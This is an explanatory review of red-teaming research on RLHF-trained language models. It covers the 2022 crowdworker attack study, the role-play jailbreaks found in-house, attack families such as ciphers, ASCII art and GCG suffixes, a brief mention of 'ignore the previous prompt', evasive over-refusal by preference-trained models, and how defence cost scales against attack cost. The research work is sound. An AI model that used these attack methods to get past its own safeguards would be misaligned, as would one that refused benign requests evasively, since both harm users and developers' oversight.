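# Red teaming of RLHF-trained language models: does resistance to known attacks grow with scale while novel attacks still succeed?

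## What is tested, and what counts as a known or a novel attack?

Red teaming a language model means attacking it, by hand or with a program, to find and measure its failures. These models are large neural networks that companies first train to predict text and then train to act as assistants, which includes refusing requests for help with, for example, a burglary. Since 2022, the best-known method for the second stage has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. Red teamers then test whether they can get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

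*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported that RLHF-trained models become harder to attack as they grow, yet testers have kept finding attacks that work on each new generation. Whether these findings actually conflict depends on what counts as the model, as growth, and as a new attack.

### How RLHF works, and where attacks enter it

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how the AI company Anthropic trained models with RLHF. The process starts with comparisons made by crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and saw two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, and the other answer then counted as the better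 one.

Those pairs train a preference model, a language model that outputs a single score *r* for an answer. The training loss, the quantity that training drives down, comes from the same company's earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021):

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\mathrm{bad}} - r_{\mathrm{good}}}\right)$$

The loss is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one, and it grows when the order is wrong. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when the worse answer leads by two points. The scores also predict people's choices. If an answer leads by one point, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

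Then comes reinforcement learning. The assistant (the "policy") writes an answer to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{total}} = r_{\mathrm{PM}} - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{policy} \,\|\, \mathrm{policy}_0)$$

or: the preference score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The term *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities for text have moved from where they began, and λ sets the price of moving.

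The penalty is there because a preference model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it produces answers that score well without being better. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy against a preference model fitted to half of the data and graded it with a second model fitted to the other half. The two scores agreed early in training but later disagreed. Their penalty did little to prevent this. They set λ to 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the deduction was usually under 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of being preferred. They suspected they could have dropped the penalty.

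Attacks enter this pipeline at two points. The first is the comparison data, which includes about 44,000 comparisons from attacks, or very roughly 11,000 conversations. The second is the set of prompts used for reinforcement learning. The team took 137,000 prompts, helpful and hostile together, from the human side of its comparison data, and added 369,000 that a language model wrote in imitation of human ones. About twenty crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data, so the attacks used in training were largely ones that a couple of dozen people thought of, along with machine-made imitations.

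Red-team workers always steered towards the worse answer, so the data showed what to avoid but almost nothing about how to reply well to a hostile user, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Bai and colleagues also wrote that they had worked on average-case behaviour and had not addressed the worst case. This is the most important limit for red teaming, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

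Later versions of the recipe repeat over several rounds. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a small model in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful attacks to the next round's prompts. This process, called adversarial training, turns novel attacks into known ones.

### What "RLHF-trained" covers in 2026

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the first big change within the year, replacing the human labels for harm with a model's own. The model answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer against a written principle, rewrote it, and was trained on the rewrite. A model then picked the better of two answers according to the principles, which numbered only about ten, and its picks were used to train the preference model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The harmful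 prompts came from the earlier red-teaming experiments, so the stock of human-written attacks stayed much the same.

Many current models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on an automated attacker, describes how such models get their safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates complete demonstrations of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for handling malicious prompts properly. The reward can come from a program that checks whether the model kept to a rule or, for other tasks, from a written rubric for how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, rather than from a preference model. The attacks can come from people, other models, or an attacker that trains alongside the defender.

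Developers also put separate filters around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the system, and offline detection of abusive users. A classifier here is a separate program, with its own training data, that sorts content into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the policy behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier on new data built from that policy, so that it would block fewer harmless questions.

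"RLHF-trained" has become a loose label for a model whose refusals come from reinforcement learning on some mix of human, machine and rule-based feedback, usually inside a larger system. The 2022 results concern models alone, whereas a result for a 2026 product concerns the whole system unless the testers switched the filters off. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If an attack fails on Fable, a filter may have blocked it, in which case the test doesn't show how the underlying model would have answered.

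### The terms of a test

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, for example by wrapping the request in fiction. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests on a given system.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the model follows instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user's message overrides the rules of the developer who built the product. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something the model reads during a task, such as a recipe page with a buried line ordering it to answer in rhyme. A model facing a jailbreak should decline or give a safe answer, whereas a model facing an indirect injection should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task.

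Both are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds. An ASR means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, prompt length, computation and expert hours the attacker may use. Wallace and colleagues count a case as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, and they plot the rate against the number of queries. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 63% of the time, so the same model could accurately be reported as having an ASR of 1% or 63%, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

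The figure also depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack worked. Human judges often disagree. In the first RLHF study, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on the better of two answers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Automatic judges also make mistakes. When OpenAI reran a set of human-written injections on its model GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but human inspection found that the grader was wrong. When attacks succeed that rarely, the judge's errors can be as common as real successes.

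A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so careful studies also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Four things people call scale

In the 2022 studies, scale means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last.

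General capability means a model's score on a benchmark, such as a broad multiple-choice exam. It tends to rise with parameter count among models trained the same way, but a newer model can outscore an older one several times its size.

Training compute is the total computation used to make a model. The share used for safety can grow independently of the rest. For example, OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models.

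Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it responds, for example to reason longer or write several drafts. The 2022 team had a model write several answers, usually sixteen, and used the preference model to choose among them. Attackers can also use inference compute.

"Bigger models are harder to attack" can therefore mean at least four different things, and comparisons between products rarely separate them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is more capable and also went through new robustness training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

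### Three grades of novelty

Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the training data include attacks in which a user asks the model to play the detective explaining the case.

1. **The same attack repeated.** A user sends that request again, perhaps with another novel's title in it.
2. **A variant of a known family.** A user asks the model to play the prosecutor making a closing speech. This is still role-play, with a different surface.
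3. **A new family.** Nobody in training tried anything except role-play, and a user asks for the ending as a set of crossword clues. The mechanism is now encoding.

Studies often use "novel" for both the second and third grades. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures the first and second. It gives defences a few examples of each of six attack strategies, then tests them on fresh attacks of the same kind and on an altered version of each strategy. For a strategy that hides requests in a cipher, the examples used the Caesar cipher or character codes, and the altered version used Morse. After one example per strategy, the best defence cut the ASR more than 240-fold on the familiar versions and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Both cuts are large, but the second is much smaller, even though the test included no new family of attacks. One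 altered version only added more examples to an already long prompt, which is closer to a larger attack budget than to a new method.

To reach the third grade, testers have to keep a whole family of attacks out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector this way, removing every example of one type, training on the rest, and then testing on the missing type. Detection was near perfect for some types, and the paper's explanation is that similar types had stayed in the training data. Types with different names can therefore belong to the same family. Someone has to judge whether their mechanisms differ, and reasonable people will disagree.

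Whether an attack is novel also depends on what a particular model was trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which defends a model by selecting and rescaling some of its internal components, trained one version only on plain harmful requests, one only on human-written jailbreaks, and one only on strings found by a search program called GCG. Human-written jailbreaks are therefore a known attack for the second version and a novel one for the other two. The version trained on plain requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, against 96.6% for a version trained on all three kinds. This is encouraging, but the attacks were new only to the added defence, and the underlying model's earlier safety training may well have covered such attacks.

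Whether an attack is novel depends on when the model was trained. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 published attacks by the date they appeared, including instructions to ignore the previous prompt (November 2022), GCG (July 2023), requests in other languages (October 2023), and words drawn as ASCII art (February 2024). A developer training a model today could include all of them in training.

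In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how far later attacks reuse the skills found in earlier ones. They broke 32 attack papers down into component skills, built a dictionary of about 400 basic skills from attacks published before 15 August 2024, and tried to describe later attacks with it. On average, five to seven entries were enough to reconstruct a skill from a later attack. If that holds up, truly new families of attacks are rarer than the number of new papers suggests. I put less weight on the result as a forecast, because describing a known attack in terms of old skills is much easier than predicting a new one, and a model that resists each skill separately may still fail when they are combined.

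Developers can use their own records to sort attacks into known and novel. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and separate new rounds of automated red teaming. Outsiders seldom know what went into training, so they have to use publication dates, which can mislead. The developer's own testers may already have found an attack that was published after the model's release, and an old, famous attack may never have entered the training data. If a product's filters change between releases, testers need to use the date of the last update as the cut-off instead of the release date.

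## What did the first large study of scale find?

The claim that RLHF-trained models become harder to attack as they grow comes from 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released in August 2022. The claim holds on only one of their two main measures of success. The attacks also came from the same pool of people, doing the same task, as the attacks used in training.

### The attackers and the twelve models

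The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and seventeen from the freelancing site Upwork. Their instructions were to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They saw a short list of example topics but could try what they liked, as long as they kept to one topic per conversation and avoided obvious profanity. Before starting, each worker wrote a sentence or so about their plan.

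Conversations were meant to last about four turns, and most lasted one to four. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two answers, and so had two chances to get a harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

The assistant was one of twelve models, which covered four types in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. The table gives the number of attacks on each model.

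| Model type | What was added for safety | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing; one example conversation sets the format | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Fourteen example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes sixteen answers, and the worker sees the two that a preference model ranks least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
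| RLHF | Reinforcement learning on the prompted model, with the preference model's score as the reward | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Nearly half of the attacks went to the 52B prompted model, because Ganguli and colleagues needed the comparisons from those attacks to train the preference model. Rejection sampling and RLHF both depend on that preference model, so workers must have attacked the prompted model for some time before the other two types existed. The random assignment therefore can't have covered all twelve models from the start. People who attacked the RLHF models had probably had more practice, which would make RLHF look slightly worse than it should compared with the other types. This bias matters much less when comparing RLHF models of different sizes.

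### Two measures of success

The workers' own ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4. They reported success about 35% of the time.

The other measure is a harmlessness score from the preference model. It scores each of the assistant's answers in light of everything that came before, and a lower score means a more harmful answer. The score for the whole conversation is the lowest one in it:

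$$h_{\min} = \min_{t}\; r(\mathrm{answer}_t \mid \mathrm{conversation\ so\ far})$$

In an invented example, a worker wants help cheating at a village pumpkin contest. The worker first asks how the judges weigh the entries, and the assistant explains (score 1.9). The worker asks whether anyone has ever cheated, and the assistant tells a few stories (0.6). The worker then asks how to make a pumpkin heavier without anyone noticing, and the assistant suggests pumping it full of water (−1.4). When the worker asks for more ideas, the assistant refuses and recommends entering honestly (2.1). The minimum score is −1.4, and the final refusal does not raise it. The mean would be 0.8, which makes the conversation look harmless.

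The minimum is appropriate because a single bad answer can do damage. Ganguli and colleagues also tried the mean, which made no significant difference to their results.

Preference model scores have no natural unit, because the model learns only from differences between the scores of answers to the same message. Training never directly compares an answer about pumpkins with an answer about burglary. In their paper on the training method, Bai and colleagues described raw scores as "not directly meaningful" and worked with differences. An average score over thousands of unrelated conversations is harder to interpret than it looks, though it can still show which model does better.

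Attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to get lower harmlessness scores. But the scores varied widely at every rating, so Ganguli and colleagues reported both measures.

### What changed with size

On the harmlessness score, the RLHF models became clearly harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types stayed roughly flat. On the workers' ratings, no type, including RLHF, showed a clear trend with size. The paper's abstract and the policy memo that Ganguli and colleagues published a month later for a general audience give only the first result, so the finding became known without its main qualification.

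The team was surprised that the ratings showed no trend with scale. Their earlier work had typically found that larger models produce more toxic text, which gave them some reason to expect larger models to be easier to attack. They were also surprised that the fourteen example conversations barely helped, because the same examples had made models much less toxic in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, especially at 52B. The researchers suggested that fixed prompts are less hostile than a person who adapts to the replies.

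The workers rated rejection sampling the hardest type to attack at every size. On the harmlessness score, RLHF matched it only at 52B. Since rejection sampling's score stayed flat with size, a 2.7B model that picked from sixteen answers must have scored about as well as the 52B RLHF model, so a high score didn't require a large model. Reinforcement learning seems to have become better with size at training the policy to give answers the preference model favors. Rejection sampling instead uses the preference model to select answers, which requires generating sixteen drafts per answer and running a second model of equal size to rank them. The score also favors rejection sampling, because the preference model picks the answers and very likely grades them too. The workers' ratings, which also put rejection sampling first, don't have this problem.

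Some of the rejection-sampling models' resistance came from evasiveness. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that these models were harmless largely because they avoided answering. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues later wrote that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers and that the preference models had probably learned to do the same. When Bai and colleagues told new workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, the measured gap in harmlessness between models trained only to be helpful and models trained to be both helpful and harmless became much smaller.

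Evasion could also distort a test made of short conversations. Bai and colleagues noticed that after one objectionable message, their earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. A model that does this is unlikely to say anything harmful in the remaining turns, but it also fails to help someone who follows a clumsy question with a reasonable one. Ganguli and colleagues didn't measure how often their models refused harmless requests, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement with size came from evasion.

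Even the most resistant model types gave many harmful answers. In one conversation, a rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question and only began to hold back as the requests got worse. In another, an RLHF model helped for a while, partly with invented information, before it refused. Better average resistance is useful to a developer who wants fewer bad conversations, but it is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying until the model gives a harmful answer.

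### How strong is the evidence for a trend?

The most obvious problem is that the preference model supplied the reward during RLHF and then graded the result. According to a footnote in the paper, RLHF models should do well on the score by design. Bai and colleagues also found that their trained policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where preference models had few examples to learn from and scored less reliably.

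The score does carry some information about harm, though. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a separate collection of a few thousand conversations in which people had labelled the AI's replies as harmful or not, and the harmful replies got significantly lower scores. But the models that wrote those replies had not been trained to raise this score, so the test can't show how well the score works on models that had.

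A less obvious problem is that the preference model grew along with the policy. Ganguli and colleagues matched their sizes, so the 2.7B policy was trained against a 2.7B preference model. Bai and colleagues had found that smaller preference models are easier to exploit, and that policies trained against them eventually scored poorly with a 52B preference model. Nearly all of the comparison data also came from 52B models, so a small model's answers were unlike those the preference model had been trained on, and training at small sizes was less stable. The small RLHF models therefore had weaker preference models and less suitable data, as well as fewer parameters.

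The trend shows that the whole recipe worked better at 52B, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's size. To isolate it, researchers would have to train policies of every size against the same preference model and then red team them. Bai and colleagues trained such policies to study over-optimisation, but they evaluated them with other preference models instead of red teamers.

Three sizes are also very few. If size made no difference at all, three scores would still come out in rising order one time in six. With four model types, the chance that at least one of them does so is

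$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.52$$

if the types are independent. This is too harsh as a verdict on the RLHF result, because each average covers more than two thousand attacks and luck in the choice of attacks would mostly cancel out. Luck in training wouldn't. Two training runs at the same size can produce models that differ in how easily they give way, and the paper has no repeated runs to show by how much.

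The workers' ratings avoid the problem of a model grading its own pupil, and they showed no trend. How much should that count against the claim? Not a great deal, because people disagreed a lot about what success means. Three reviewers reread 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model, and gave their own ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\mathrm{observed}} - p_{\mathrm{chance}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{chance}}}$$

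which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when ratings of 3 and 4 counted as success and everything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was left out. If about a third of the attacks were successes, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters gave the same verdict roughly 77% of the time, against 56% by chance.

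Random disagreement would mostly average out over thousands of attacks, but shifts in workers' standards would not. Bai and colleagues warned in *Constitutional AI* that workers may have their own biases about how to use the 0-to-4 scale. A worker who has struggled to break a resistant assistant may also give a 3 to a lapse that would have received a 1 in an easier target, which would make a real trend look weaker. Workers' knowledge also limited the ratings, because most people can't tell whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work, and the models often made things up. When the researchers checked some of the addresses the assistant gave in a cluster of 916 attacks seeking personal information, the addresses did not appear to be real.

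So the measure that shows a trend is biased in favour of RLHF, and the other is too crude to settle the question. The larger RLHF models probably did give less harmful answers to this crowd, but we can't tell from this study how much less harmful.

### The same crowd in training and in testing

About fifty of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Some were also much better at it than others, so a model could look weak merely because it met the wrong people. Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model that predicts the outcome *y* of an attack, either the rating or the harmlessness score:

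$$y = \beta_{\mathrm{size}} + \beta_{\mathrm{type}} + \beta_{\mathrm{size}\times\mathrm{type}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{intent} + \delta\,\mathrm{platform} + u_{\mathrm{worker}} + \varepsilon$$

The term *u* gives each worker their own level of skill. "Intent" is the preference model's score for the plan the worker wrote beforehand, which adjusts for some workers attempting more harmful attacks than others, and "platform" separates Mechanical Turk from Upwork. The term β<sub>size×type</sub> lets size matter more for one type of model than for another, as the claim about RLHF requires, and ε is the unexplained variation. The main results held with these adjustments, so differences in skill between workers are unlikely to explain the trend.

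The adjustment can't account for attacks that no worker tried. The preference model learned from attacks on the 52B prompted model, and workers from the same pool attacked the RLHF models, using the same interface and instructions. They wrote new prompts and could adapt to the replies they got, so the test was harder than a replay of old prompts. Still, it mostly measured resistance to repeats and variants of known attacks. In the policy memo, Ganguli and colleagues likewise limited the claim, writing that red teaming shows which safety techniques are more resilient against "a given corpus of adversarial inputs".

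That corpus covered many kinds of harm, but some attacks were repetitive and at least one kind was missing. When reviewers tagged a sample by topic, the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Attacks involving lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm is subtler. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and varied the group and the letter. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, however long those took, which made a quick template attractive. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

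Later models resist almost all of these attacks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) included them in a suite of fixed safety tests, in which two language models act as judges and 1 is the safest possible score. By November 2025, six leading models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the attacks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry *Anthropic Red Team* covers a version with 995 items and results for 81 models. It marks the test as saturated, meaning that the test no longer distinguishes between good models.

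A fixed prompt can't react to a refusal the way the original workers could, so these scores don't show that the same people would fail today. The scores also don't carry over to other harmful requests. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts in the same suite, the six models scored between 0.40 and 0.98. xAI's Grok-4 scored lowest, despite scoring 0.96 on the 2022 attacks.

### Role-play attacks that the crowd missed

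Ganguli and colleagues also attacked their models informally in-house and found successful types of attack that were absent from the data they released. They described one, which they called a roleplay attack, in which a staff member asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character and the model complied. When the character was based on a web forum notorious for abuse, the model produced the kind of harmful and offensive text found there.

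The researchers attributed the attack's success to the model's helpfulness. Role-play is an ordinary request, and the hostile conversations in the training data had apparently never paired it with a harmful result. So role-play was a novel attack for these models in the strict sense that training had included no attacks from that family.

The task may have led more than three hundred people to miss it over about seven months by directing their attention to subjects rather than methods of attack. The instructions offered example topics, and the reviewers' twenty tags sorted attacks by kind of harm. A collection can cover dozens of harmful subjects and still contain only a few ways of asking about them. Anthropic's staff also knew how the models had been trained, which may have helped them guess where the training would fail.

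The role-play finding is anecdotal compared with the rest of the paper. Ganguli and colleagues didn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, and they didn't compare the three model sizes, so their results don't show whether the 52B model resisted role-play better than the 2.7B model did.

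## Does model size alone make a model harder to attack?

Model size alone does not reliably make a model harder to attack. In experiments without safety training, larger models resist attacks better on only some tasks. Size helps more consistently once models get safety training, because larger models need fewer examples to reach the same resistance.

The 2022 study couldn't separate these effects because its smaller RLHF models also had weaker preference models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came much closer to separating them by attacking families of models that differ little except in size.

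### Ten sizes of one model

The team mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They replaced each model's output layer with a smaller one that chooses between two answers, which left the smallest model with 7.6 million parameters and the largest with 11.6 billion. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Alibaba has not released the training data, so outsiders can't check whether the Qwen2.5 models differ only in size.

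Most of the tests used classification instead of conversation. The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two assistant replies was more helpful or more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. A model with 7.6 million parameters can't hold a conversation, but it can recognise spam with 98% accuracy, so classification allowed a comparison across three orders of magnitude in model size. It also showed clearly whether an attack had worked. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of items that a model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The tests differ from jailbreaking, but the filters that developers put around their products are also classifiers.

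For the seventh task, refusal, the team sent harmful requests to the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained to act as assistants and refuse such requests. GPT-4o judged the answers.

All three attacks add a short string, usually gibberish, to the prompt. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG improves a string step by step, using the target model's gradients to estimate how changes to the input would alter the output. BEAST builds a string piece by piece and keeps the most promising candidates. None of them uses role-play or persuasion, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that people write by hand.

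### Size without safety training

On film reviews, larger models seemed much harder to attack. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam, and size had no obvious benefit on judging helpfulness. These classification results are medians of at least three training runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain the reversals.

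The exception was the refusal task, where each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted GCG better than the one before it. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the Instruct models had received but the classifiers had not. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they didn't compare the same chat models with and without safety training, and Alibaba may have trained the sizes differently.

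The team counted only requests that a model had refused before any attack. The smallest model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests at that stage, compared with 98% for the largest, so it was tested mostly on requests that were easy for it to refuse. This likely biased the comparison in its favor, yet attacks still succeeded against it more often, which makes the trend more convincing.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

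To study the effect of safety training directly, the team adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they used GCG to generate 200 new attacks against the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing ordinary items with attacks from the pool. They used a longer search in later rounds because attacks of a fixed strength soon stopped working.

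On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, but used more computation overall because each round required more.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data for eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, and estimated how much training each needed to bring GCG's success on spam down to 10%. With *N* as the number of parameters, the estimates were

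$$\text{examples} \propto N^{-0.42}, \qquad \text{compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

A model ten times as large would need about 38% as many examples, but each would take about ten times as much computation to process, so total computation would be nearly four times as high.

How efficient larger models are to defend depends on whether the compute is measured in absolute terms or relative to pretraining. Howe and colleagues called larger models less compute-efficient because defending them takes more compute in absolute terms. Canale compared that compute with pretraining compute, which grows tenfold for a Pythia model ten times as large, and found that the share needed for defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as model size increased across the range.

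The exponent for compute may be too low. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds against a slowly strengthening attack, while the largest Pythia model trained for only five, and the slower schedule probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the 95% interval for them alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low.

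Larger models may also need fewer examples partly because they start closer to the target. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates. Where a larger model began with an advantage, it kept the advantage without extending it, and would therefore reach the target in fewer rounds.

### Moving the attack within the prompt

In the results so far, the models faced the same attack they had trained against. Howe and colleagues also tested whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. They trained models against GCG strings at the end of the prompt, then attacked them with a different method or at a different position in the prompt.

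Models of every size kept much of their resistance when the attack method changed to BEAST, and size gave no particular advantage. But BEAST is the weaker attack, and it also puts its string at the end of the prompt.

Changing the position of the GCG string mattered much more. With the string 90% of the way through the text, larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance on spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly as training went on or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted the string when it came at the start.

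Both tests used the same search method, so the attacks were variants of a known family. Moving the string back by a tenth of the text was enough to produce different results for large and small models, and moving it to the start defeated both.

Howe and colleagues suggest that the ability to generalise grows with scale, and that an attack at the start of a prompt is too different from the training examples for the models they tested. If so, a much larger model might resist it. A less hopeful possibility, which they didn't test, is that the models learned to discount odd strings near the end of a prompt, and that larger models apply this lesson only a little more broadly. In that case, adding parameters might never be enough without training on attacks in other places. The results don't show which explanation is right. Attacks at the start also take a lot of compute, so the team tried them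 with only one training run per model.

How large a model needs to be also depends on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters could transfer its resistance to the 90% position on the spam task, but not on the much harder task of judging harmlessness.

Larger models did not do better in every transfer test. When the team trained Pythia models against RandomToken, a weak attack, and then attacked them with GCG, the training cut GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on the small models, but by less on the larger ones. Canale found that this training never brought GCG's success rate below 10% at any model size.

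### The price of attack and the price of defence

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. Let *D* be the computation used for adversarial training, and let *A* be the computation an attacker needs to reach a fixed ASR, which they set at 2%. For a model of a given size, the relation is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes:

$$\log A = s \log D + c$$

The slope *s* measures how quickly the price of an attack rises as the defender spends more. If *s* is 1, doubling the defence budget doubles the price of an attack. If *s* is 0.5, the defender has to spend four times as much to double it, because

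$$4^{0.5} = 2$$

Suppose a defender uses 100 units and the attacker needs 10. With *s* at 0.5, the attacker needs 20 units if the defender uses 400, and 100 units if the defender uses 10,000. If both sides quadruple their original amounts, the attacker has 40 units but needs only 20, so the attack will succeed more than 2% of the time.

In the experiments, the slope *s* was below 1 at every size, so attackers gained when both sides increased spending at the same rate. The slope was even lower when the attack used a new method or position.

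The slope is empirical, but diminishing returns are a likely reason for it. Early rounds of training fix weaknesses that are easy to find. Later rounds require a longer search for each attack that still works. That search may uncover weaknesses that few other attacks would exploit, while an attacker needs only one string that works.

*c*, the height of the line, was higher for larger models, which helped the defender. The slope describes the effect of further training on the same model, while *c* changes when the developer switches to a larger one. Attackers can therefore have the advantage at every size, even as that advantage shrinks with larger models.

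Some of the rise in *c* is simple arithmetic. Each step of an attack on a model ten times as large costs about ten times as much, and so does each step of adversarial training. Suppose the larger model were no harder to fool, step for step. If the smaller model's line is *A* = *kD<sup>s</sup>*, the larger model's line would be

$$\frac{A}{10} = k\left(\frac{D}{10}\right)^{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = 10^{\,1-s}\, k\, D^{s}$$

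With *s* at 0.5, the line rises by a factor of about 3.2 even though the larger model is just as easy to fool. But larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break and needed fewer training rounds, so this arithmetic doesn't explain the whole shift.

Howe and colleagues argue that if the lines keep rising with size, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation, and *D* leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model. *D* is also the compute used once to protect the model on every input, while *A* is the compute needed to attack a single input. An attack that takes less compute than the defence may still take too much to repeat thousands of times, unless the attacker finds one string that works on many inputs.

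### Size within other model families

The best-known evidence against an effect of size is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), which tested chat models against a range of attacks. It compared sizes within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness. Differences between families were much larger. The GCG attack succeeded on 30% of harmful requests against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and on 67% against Vicuna of the same size. The paper concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

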